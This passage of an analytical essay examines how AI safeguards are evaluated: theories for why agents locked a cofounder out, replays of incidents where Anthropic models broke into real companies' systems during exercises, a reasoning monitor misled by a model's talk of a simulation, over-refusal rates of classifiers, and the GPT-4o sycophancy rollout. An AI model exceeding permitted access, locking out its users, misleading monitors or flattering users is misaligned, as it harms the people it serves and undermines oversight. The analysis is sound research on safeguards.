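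Campos points out that recent incidents cluster around cybersecurity, as his theory predicts. But companies tell models to attack things in cybersecurity tests, so almost any theory would predict break-ins there. Anthropic's four incidents fit his account rather badly. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products, and they were too willing to hack, whereas Campos worries about models that are averse to it. This doesn't refute his theory, because the models could still have had limits learned in training.

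The lockout has several other possible explanations. hadad blames the way the agents refused. An agent that objects to a task can stop and tell the user, leaving the AI provider to decide whether to ban the account or call the authorities. If this is right, developers could train agents to refuse passively and keep every safeguard. The disagreement with Campos is mostly about whether a model can learn to refuse firmly without also learning to treat the user as an enemy.

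The agents may also have mistaken the cofounder for an intruder. hadad warns that an attacker could plant a file or an email that makes a user look dangerous, and an innocent file could have the same effect. An agent that cared only about protecting the company might then lock the user out, even if it had no training against misuse.

Alternatively, the fault may lie in the group. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups, and that misbehaviour might spread across copies of the same model. One agent's mistaken suspicion could therefore spread to the other agents. Anthropic has a set-up that could test this. Its researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum, asked them to look for software flaws, and compared them with agents working in parallel in the standard way. Running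 a lockout scenario under both arrangements would show whether communication makes lockouts more likely.

Finally, the agents could lock someone out only because they had permission to change who had access. That permission doesn't explain why they did it, but removing it would probably have prevented the lockout.

### The three studies that Campos proposed

Campos says that a decision this consequential needs experimental evidence, and he proposes three ways to get it.

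The first test is to write a series of prompts that range from nearly cybersecurity to obviously unrelated, and measure how often a model acts against its user at each step. Campos predicts a steep rise near cybersecurity. Teams outside the AI companies could run this test, and finding no rise would be strong evidence against his explanation. A steep rise would be weaker support than it seems, because security work also involves passwords, intruders and power over other people's accounts, any of which might make an agent behave differently. Repeating the series for biology, where there are no accounts to lock, would help separate these explanations. Developers guard against biological weapons too, so if safeguards cause the paranoia, it should also appear as prompts approach dangerous biology.

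The second study would measure what share of serious recent cyberattacks relied on closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Campos suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic each look up the share due to their own models and double it to estimate the total. If the total is above 50%, he thinks the case for removing the trained-in cybersecurity safeguards is obvious.

Doubling is a crude way to estimate the companies' combined share of attacks. If Anthropic's models accounted for 10% of attacks and OpenAI's for 30%, Anthropic would estimate 20% and OpenAI 60%, but the combined share would be 40%. A bigger problem is that the threshold ignores attacks that never happened. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks with closed models, safeguards stop 80 of them, and another 15 attacks succeed with open models. Closed models then account for 20 of the 35 successful attacks,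 or 57%, so under the rule, the companies would remove safeguards that stop 80% of attempts with their models. A high share does show that some attackers get through, but to know whether the safeguards are worth having, the companies would also need to estimate how many attackers give up or fail.

The third study, the best of the three, would measure misbehaviour under every combination of trained-in limits and external filters, from none to very strict. Campos suspects, without much confidence, that filters alone could cause some of the misbehaviour, because a filter that shuts down an agent ends that agent's existence. The table gives four invented sets of results, in lockouts per 1,000 runs, with the most natural interpretation of each.

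| Reduced limits, no filter | Reduced limits, strict filter | Full limits, no filter | Full limits, strict filter | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Trained-in limits |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | The filter |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | The combination of the two |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Something else, such as permissions or group behaviour |

The first row would support removing or redesigning the trained-in limits while keeping the filters. The second would support the reverse, and the last would leave very little support for Campos's theory.

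Campos suggests comparing public models with versions that have reduced cybersecurity limits, such as those for government customers. If those versions also had other special training, it would confound the comparison. Also, a filter can make a model act fearful only if the model has some information about it. If training alongside a filter causes that behavior, switching the filter off for the test won't remove it, and the researchers would wrongly blame the trained-in limits. They would need at least one model trained without a filter.

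### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports seldom mention the runs in which nothing happened, though Anthropic's case is an exception. TechSpot reports that the first review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which involved break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. Even this figure is hard to use, because it mixes runs in which a model was stuck and had a way out with runs in which the exercise went normally. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Someone worried about testing as a whole might reasonably use the 1 in 23,500 figure, but the rates from the simulated exercise are the ones that should inform a decision to run a badly configured test.

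Reports also leave out the incidents that a safeguard prevented, because a blocked attack usually has no victim to describe it. Aviation partly solves this by collecting reports of near misses. AI companies could similarly publish how many actions their safeguards blocked and how many of those a human reviewer judged harmful. Without the second number, a safeguard that blocks everything would look the most successful.

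Other incidents go unreported, sometimes because nobody has noticed them. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search had missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged, and found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins of this kind at one company. But the late discovery also shows how much the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look, so a sudden run of disclosures, like the one in the summer of 2026, may partly reflect more searching.

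### Replaying an incident

Researchers can rerun part of an incident from its log. They cut the log just before an important decision, give the model everything up to that point, and let it continue. They do this many times because the model may act differently each time. Then they change one thing in the log, such as a warning message, and repeat the process. This turns the anecdote into a controlled comparison, with the unedited replays as the control condition.

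Anthropic did this with three of its incidents. In one, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack, which seems to reflect well on the model. The table shows what happened when Anthropic replayed that moment and another, in which Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its practice target.

| Model | Change to the log | Outcome counted | Share of replays |
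|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | None | Backed off within ten turns | 5.5% |
| Research model | Company made to look fictitious | Backed off within ten turns | 0% |
| Research model | Neutral sentence added to its reasoning | Backed off within ten turns | 14% |
| Research model | Statement that the target was real added to its reasoning | Backed off within ten turns | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Accessed the real company's system | 69% |
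| Opus 4.7 | Record showing an established business | Accessed the real company's system | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | Accessed the real company's system | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | Accessed the real company's system | 0% |

The research model's good behaviour was mostly luck, at least at that moment. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten turns, it would have had about an even chance of still carrying on after 120 turns. If a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

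For Opus 4.7, the replays suggest a simple remedy, which is to state in the initial instructions which systems are off limits. None of the original instructions had done this, and the model had not considered whether it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already accepted that it was. Mythos 5, whose original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, may need more than a better instruction at the start. A reminder to stay within the exercise made it stop in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

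Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents. The classifiers that it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those for its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation misled them. These checks are much better evidence for a safeguard than an anecdote like the one about the car dealership, but they measure only whether the safeguard catches incidents. A classifier that blocked all hacking would also have caught all three, but it would have made the legitimate exercises impossible.

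Replays also have limits. They start partway through, so a model may be continuing a pattern it would not have begun. An edit can also have an effect regardless of its content. Adding a neutral sentence seems to have raised the research model's rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so 14% is the fairer baseline for the other sentences Anthropic inserted in the same place. Other AI models graded most of the results. Finally, a replay can show what would have changed a decision, but not how often models face that decision.

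The lockout would be a good candidate for this treatment. With the agents' logs, the developer could go back to a point before any agent suspected the cofounder and run the scenario several hundred times unchanged. It could then repeat the runs with the external filter off, with one agent instead of a group, with proof of the cofounder's identity, and with a version of the model that has weaker trained-in limits. The last change needs the most care, because in a replay the new version would start from a history that another model wrote, and this may change how it acts. Running the scenario from the beginning would avoid that problem. If lockouts became rare only when the limits were weaker, Campos would have a strong case. If proof of identity was enough to stop them, the company could fix the problem without removing any safeguard.

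## Are users right when they say a safeguard made a model worse?

A user who complains that a safeguard has ruined a model is usually claiming that the answers got worse, that they got a lot worse, and that the safeguard is the cause. The first claim can be true when the others are false. Most complaints never get tested, but in 2026 Anthropic's customers made several that people could later check against logs, reruns or benchmark scores.

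### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March 2026, users began to report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was doing worse work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the investigation that followed. At first the company struggled to tell the reports from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It eventually found three causes:

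| Change | Purpose | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | Shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster resumption | March 26 to April 10 |
| Instruction limiting the length of answers | Less verbose output | April 16 to April 20 |

The deletion was supposed to happen once per idle session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so the model kept working while losing the record of why it had chosen its actions. Users accurately described this as forgetfulness and repetition. Some also complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic thinks was a side effect of the same bug. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from Anthropic's staff.

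So the users had noticed a real problem that the company's tests had missed. Many would have wrongly said that the model had got worse, when the changes were in the software around it. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. None of the three changes was a safety intervention, so anyone who blamed safety was also wrong.

The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no regressions and shipped it alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and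 Anthropic withdrew the line.

This instruction limited length, so it is not evidence that safety reduces capability. But many safety interventions are also system prompt instructions, such as to add warnings or refer medical questions to a doctor, and a developer would probably test them in much the same way. If several weeks of testing can miss the effect of a word limit, similar testing can also miss the effect of a safety instruction.

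It's hard to tell whether the 3% drop was due to chance, because Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores vary between runs. The more evaluations a company runs, the more likely it is that one of them drops by chance. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A single user probably could not have noticed a change of that size. If the 3% means three percentage points, a developer who gives Claude Code 30 tasks a day and normally sees 80% of them succeed would expect about 28 failures instead of 24 over the four days that the instruction was in effect. Luck alone would often change the total by four or more. A developer who was sure that week that the assistant had become much worse was either doing work that the instruction hurt far more than the evaluation suggests, or reacting to something else.

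Anthropic could still count the complaints per day between April 10 and April 16, when none of the three changes was in effect for users who had installed the latest version. That would give a rough idea of how many people report a decline when none of the known causes is present. If complaints hardly fell during those days, much of the spring's dissatisfaction had some other source, such as a fourth problem or the attention that the earlier complaints had attracted.

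### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable, the version for the general public, has stricter safeguards. Its classifiers flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead.

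Anthropic admitted at launch that it had tuned these safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Complaints started immediately. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to Opus 4.8. The complaint was right about both the problem and its cause, since Anthropic had said that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to the older model for the time being. Anthropic later narrowed those safeguards. According to paddo's commentary on the September release, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), Anthropic says that the biology safeguards in version 5.1 fire 85% less often on benign questions.

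Users could name the cause because Anthropic had promised to notify them whenever Opus 4.8 took over. But one set of safeguards, aimed at requests for help with developing advanced language models, initially worked without notifying the user. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) records, Anthropic "un-silenced" it by June 11 and revised its documentation to say that an Opus model now takes over, as it does for the other safeguards. A researcher who ran into the silent version could have noticed poor answers but would have had no way to connect them to a safeguard, so their complaint would have looked the same as one that had nothing to do with safeguards.

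### Less than 5% of what?

The launch figure is a rate per session, and a session can contain one request or a thousand. If each request has the same small chance p of triggering a safeguard, and a session contains n requests, then

**share of sessions affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If p is 0.1%, a safeguard triggers in about 1% of ten-request sessions but in 63% of thousand-request sessions. If most sessions are short, the average over all sessions depends mostly on them, so a developer who leaves agents running overnight could see safeguards trigger in most sessions while the overall figure stays below 5%. In practice, triggers cluster by subject, so most users see them in a smaller share of sessions and a few, like the security engineer in the earlier rerouting example, see them in a larger share.

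Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. When several agents worked together, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but it completed under 1% of all turns. A critic could accurately say that safeguards had interfered with nearly three quarters of the runs, and Anthropic could accurately say that they had affected almost none of the turns.

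The rate also changes a great deal with the work:

| Work | Version | Unit | Share that safeguards affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early use, as Anthropic reported it at launch | Fable 5 | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Fable 5 | Trials | 20.9% |
| Toolathlon (office and web tasks) | Fable 5.1 | Trials | 4.6% |
| ProgramBench with several agents | Fable 5.1 | Runs | 72% |
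| ProgramBench with several agents | Fable 5.1 | Turns | Under 1% |
| A simulated attack on coding agents | Fable 5.1 | Requests | 95% |

*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026) gives the Terminal-Bench rate, drawing on Anthropic's June documentation. The rate for the simulated attack comes from paddo. The 95% rate is not a reason to complain, because those requests were meant to look malicious.

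These figures mix harmless requests with ones that the safeguards exist to stop, so none of them is a false positive rate. A company that wanted to answer complaints directly would publish the share of harmless requests that its classifiers flag, broken down by occupation. Anthropic published the launch figure on launch day and based it on "early data", so it describes people who used the model before the public did. That figure and the complaints from the following weeks could both be accurate.

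Anthropic also said that in sessions with no fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. This is nearly true by definition, since the two share a model and the claim excludes every session where the difference between them had an effect.

### Did Fable get weaker in July?

Soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models, then restored it. paddo, who attributes the suspension to an export ban, writes that when Fable 5 came back in July, users insisted it had become "dumber". BridgeBench, an outside testing group, reran its tests within a day. By paddo's account, the rerun showed that the model's weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo concluded that Anthropic had restricted the model without weakening it.

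The rerouting is believable, because Anthropic had announced it in June. The claim about the weights is harder to support from outside, because testers can't inspect a closed model's weights. They can only check whether the model performs as before on tasks where no fallback occurs. If it does, that would be decent indirect evidence, although a small change could go undetected.

Rerouting explains why Fable does worse than Mythos, but it doesn't by itself explain the decline that users reported between June and July. Fable was already rerouting in June, when about a fifth of its Terminal-Bench trials fell back to the older model. Rerouting explains a decline only if the classifiers became stricter during the suspension, or if users returned with tasks that triggered them more often. To tell these apart, a tester would need to run the same tasks in both months and record the fallback rate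 each time.

A third explanation is that the model did not change. People who have just got a product back after an interruption, and who have heard that the authorities were worried about it, are likely to look for signs of tampering. Every model fails sometimes, so they will find failures that they take as signs.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a lasting problem for outside testers. If they test Fable without its classifiers, they measure a version the public can't use, but if they leave the classifiers on, the score can go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them. Testers can partly solve this by publishing the date, the score and the share of tasks that fell back, so that later testers can tell whether the model or the classifiers changed.

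### The gap between Fable and Mythos

Comparing Fable with Mythos comes unusually close to the ideal described at the start. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. The accompanying technical report confirms that the weights are identical, so creating the control condition required no retraining or editing. When both versions attempt the same tasks with the same software and reasoning effort, the safeguards should be the only systematic difference.

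Anthropic has published few such pairs. These are from its own tables:

| Version | Test | Fable | Mythos | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 45% | about 3 |
| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |
| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 |

The gap for version 5.1 became the best known because paddo presented it as performance lost to safety measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version confirms both scores, so paddo's figure is correct. The card does not explain the gap, but paddo quotes a footnote from the launch page in which Anthropic attributes it to "the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

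paddo goes further in two places. One is the statement that the gap must be real because the standard error is only about two points for each model. The standard error of a difference is larger than that of either score, here about 2.5 points, so a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from just above 0 to about 10 points. Some loss is likely, particularly since Anthropic says that the safeguards intervened, but its size is uncertain. The interval also covers only these 66 tasks, and a different set could give a different gap.

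The other is that the lost points came from tasks with "no cyber" in them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 emphasises areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and graphics-processor performance, but it could still include a task such as analysing an unfamiliar binary file. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the score for each task and whether it triggered the safeguards. If the whole gap came from flagged tasks that had nothing to do with security, paddo would be right.

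The word "earlier" in the footnote suggests that Anthropic ran the test with an older set of safeguards than the one it shipped. According to paddo, Anthropic says the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. If so, customers probably lose less on work like this than the 5.1-point gap that the footnote confirms.

The last row of the table uses a different test, so the table doesn't establish that the loss fell from 5.1 points in September to 0.7 in November. On that test, version 5.1's score had a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. If version 5.2's scores are similarly uncertain, a gap of 0.7 points is compatible with no loss and with a loss of several points.

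The pairs are also missing where they would be most useful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives only Mythos scores for cybersecurity and protein design. The safeguards are supposed to intervene in those areas, so the loss there should be far larger than on general tasks. For version 5, Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on tests of cyberattack skills when the classifiers were set to block requests outright. A penetration tester, whose job is to attack a client's systems with permission, would find Fable nearly useless for that work in that mode. The tester would be right to say the model had become worse, even though the safeguard was working as intended.

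That tester does have an alternative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos. Verified users lose fewer answers, but they have to complete paperwork and wait, and no benchmark includes that burden.

How much safeguards lower a model's score also depends on what happens after a classifier fires. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, whereas on most other tests an Opus model took over. Both outcomes occurred on Toolathlon. Of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, a fallback model completed all or part of 11, and the classifiers ended another four, which counted as failures. Fable succeeded in 252 trials, or 77.8%. If the four terminated trials would all have succeeded without safeguards, its score would have been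 79.0%. If the 11 rerouted trials also all failed but would have succeeded without safeguards, it would have been 82.4%. Opus 5 scored 80.6% with its classifiers switched off, so the safeguards could account for all of the gap between the two models or none of it.

Both versions in this pair went through safety training, so comparing them can't show how much safety training itself worsens a model's performance. OpenAI's comparison of refusal training with safe completion has the same limitation. Anthropic builds "helpful-only" versions without safeguards for its own tests, and publishing their scores on ordinary work would provide much of the missing evidence.

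Rerouting had one drawback that few users would think to complain about. paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one simulated attack, every success came through the fallback model, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable itself gave. This makes Fable look somewhat better than it should, since the classifier had already passed the most suspicious requests to the fallback model. Running the same attacks on Mythos alone would avoid that selection effect.

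A newer version of a model can be worse at something for reasons unrelated to safeguards. On the main part of FrontierCode, which tests whether code is fit to merge into a real project, Fable 5.1's best score was 50.9%, against 53.5% for Fable 5. Anthropic traced the drop to small changes nobody had asked for, such as an extra comment in a neighbouring file. A developer who upgraded in September and found the results messier had a fair complaint, but could easily have blamed the much-discussed safeguards. Adding an instruction to be brief reduced the problem, although a similar instruction had made coding worse in April. How an instruction affects one model is therefore a poor guide to how a similar one will affect the next.

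### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Anyone who blames a safeguard for making a model worse has to judge what would have happened without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tested how well skilled people make this kind of judgement. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

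Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the cut had been 20%. AI had actually increased their working time by 19%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 40%.

If the average task took 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 minutes with it. Developers who knew they had spent 119 minutes and thought AI had saved them 20% must have believed the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes (119 ÷ 0.8), rather than 100. They may have known how long they worked but misjudged how long the task would have taken without AI, which they never observed.

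The trial measured how AI tools affected developers' speed, not how safeguards affected the quality of answers. It also tested only tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a larger study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It reported in February 2026 that the returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

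METR didn't trust these estimates because of a selection effect. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thought the true gain was likely larger. The average effect may well have reversed since the first trial. That wouldn't make the original developers' judgement correct, since they were describing the tools they had just used.

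Users can understate the harm a safeguard does as well as exaggerate it, and their error can be larger than most of the effects in dispute. The developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI helped them. If Fable's users make the same mistake, some of them lose work to safeguards without noticing, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a safeguard is harmless.

### How to use a complaint

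Complaints are useful for finding out that a problem exists and where to look for its cause. In the spring of 2026 they revealed problems better than Anthropic's own evaluations did, and the company credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. "It forgets what it was doing after I come back from lunch" points to idle sessions, and a cluster of biologists who share a complaint points to the biology classifier.

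User complaints are poor evidence of how large a problem is. People whose work goes smoothly rarely write in to say so, and one angry thread can produce a hundred more reports. Users usually can't identify the cause either, unless the product shows it, as Fable does with its fallback notices. Campos had the same difficulty explaining the lockout.

Anthropic can test complaints about Fable unusually well because it can run the same tasks on Mythos. It would need to rerun each failed task on both versions to avoid blaming the safeguard for chance failures. If both versions solve a task 80% of the time, a user who complains has seen one of the failures, and a single rerun will probably succeed on either version. Only a difference between the two success rates, over many tasks and several attempts at each, would be evidence that the safeguard made the model worse. Adding a random sample of tasks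 that nobody complained about would then show how much the safeguard reduces performance for everyone else.

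## What can live deployment tests show?

A live test can show how people react to a safeguard because it follows real users doing their own work. They may rephrase a blocked request, give up on the product or find a way round the filter. Rerunning failed tasks shows how the safeguard changes a model's answers, but not how people respond to those changes.

Live tests also reduce the risk that the model recognises a test and behaves differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether records of its work came from tests or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. If a model is more careful when a situation looks like a test, offline results will make a safeguard look less necessary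 than it is.

### From assignment to analysis

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested new versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta randomly gave some users the new version and others the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over seven days. It measured how regularly people used the characters ("breadth") and how much active users interacted with them ("depth").

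Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement. The exception shows why live tests are worth running. An automated model of users' preferences had favoured it in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in the live test breadth of engagement hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

The depth measure has a selection effect because it averages only over people who used the product. If a safeguard drove away occasional users, average depth could rise even if nobody used the product more. Meta also checked safety separately, before the live tests, so the published results don't show whether users of the two versions encountered different amounts of harm.

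A company could adapt this design to test a safeguard:

1. It assigns users at random, not individual requests. Otherwise a blocked user could resend the request and get the other version. For business customers, it assigns whole organisations, because colleagues share work.
2. Before the test, it chooses a measure of usefulness, such as the share of tasks completed, and a measure of harm, such as the share of sessions in which reviewers find serious misuse. The reviewers don't know which version the user had. The company also decides how large a loss of usefulness it will still call negligible.
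3. It runs both versions at the same time, for at least several weeks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this. A before-and-after comparison could mistake such drift for an effect of the safeguard.
4. It compares everyone assigned to each version, including people who quit, and allows for similarities between one user's sessions.

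Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for similarity between sessions from the same user. It divides the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 10,000 sessions provide about as much information as 5,300 independent ones.

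In the first section's example, rerouting 1% of tasks lowered the overall success rate by only 0.2 points. Detecting that drop with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 630,000 tasks per group. The company could use far fewer tasks by running the classifier in both groups, rerouting flagged tasks in only one, and comparing each user's first flagged task across the groups. The success rate would be 80% without rerouting and 60% with it, and about 80 flagged tasks per group would be enough to detect that difference.

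### Running a safeguard silently

Companies often run a new classifier on all traffic in shadow mode, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. This is a good way to find mistakes before they affect anyone. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a monitor for fabricated output raised a false alarm on its first day because about ten sources legitimately repeated a star-rating field. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. That suggests the fix worked, but a monitor that could no longer detect anything would also have raised no alarms. The developers needed their separate offline tests to rule that out.

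Unlike an A/B test, a shadow run doesn't expose any users to the safeguard, so it can't show whether they would rephrase blocked requests or leave. It can also flag more requests than a live safeguard would block, because someone whose requests the classifier flags fifty times in shadow mode might have given up after one real block.

### Refusals and computing costs at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. One filter checks the user's message, and another checks the model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway. On synthetic jailbreaks seeking information about chemical weapons, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They required an estimated 23.7% more computation. In 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal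 rate by 0.38 percentage points.

That rise amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, says the rise was not statistically significant. But filters can only add refusals, so if Anthropic checked the same answers with and without them, the filters caused all 19 extra refusals. The only uncertainty would then be how well the sample represents other traffic, and the rise across all traffic would probably be between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

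In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a successor for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A cheap probe of the model's internal state screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. In a shadow run from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares it with three other designs:

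| System | Extra computing, relative to last generation | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation, and that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The saving in computation is impressive, but the drop in refusals is less certain because the 0.38% came from a sample of conversations with a different model, whereas the 0.05% is a share of queries. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, refusals fell by only about a third.

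The same post describes the 0.05% refusal rate as "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of the refused queries may have been attacks. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 of every million queries. If 450 of those were attacks, only 50 would be false positives. A fall in the refusal rate could therefore mean that the system makes fewer mistakes or that it catches fewer attacks.

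If nearly all traffic is harmless, the count means the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. That is reassuring for the average user but less so for a chemist, since Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions. The rate also depends on what the rules cover. When they trained similar filters on a different set of rules about weapons of mass destruction, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

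Someone has to read the blocked requests to find the false positives. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a shadow run of 30,204 actions by AI agents, in which a new filter flagged 161 that the existing one had allowed. The developer judged four of these to be mistakes and reviewed a sample of the rest, in which every action seemed to be a real risk. But the developer knew what the filter had decided, so a review by people who didn't know would be more convincing.

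Benchmark prompts, unlike live ones, are already labelled as harmful or safe. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), adding an input filter cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 527 out of 720 to 17, and raised refusals of safe prompts from 3 out of 250 to 27. Even so, a keyword detector had wrongly counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as one of the three original refusals.

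### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A live test can also produce a clear result on the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage in a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on April 25.

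By that Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem with the model, which flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used in its launch decision specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B test measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings it later used to evaluate it, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved in any way other than getting good ratings.

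The testers' informal judgement was better than the experiment here because it wasn't limited to measuring approval. Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over these "vibe checks". But the testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. This is also a single case, well known because the testers were right, and we don't know how often similar hunches are wrong. A company could test such a hunch by asking reviewers to compare the old and new versions' responses to users with obviously bad plans, without telling the reviewers which version is which.

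OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

Live tests would be more informative if they measured harm and usefulness together. A December 2026 search of research preprints found no A/B test of a safety intervention that did this. The search didn't cover news or company blogs, and companies may have run such tests privately. In the closest published studies, Meta randomly assigned real users but measured engagement, Anthropic measured jailbreaks and refusals on separate datasets, and OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5 on real prompts but without live users.

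### How many sessions would it take?

Rare harms require enormous live tests. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1 session in 100,000, and a safeguard would reduce this to 1 in 200,000. For rare events, the number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

**n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

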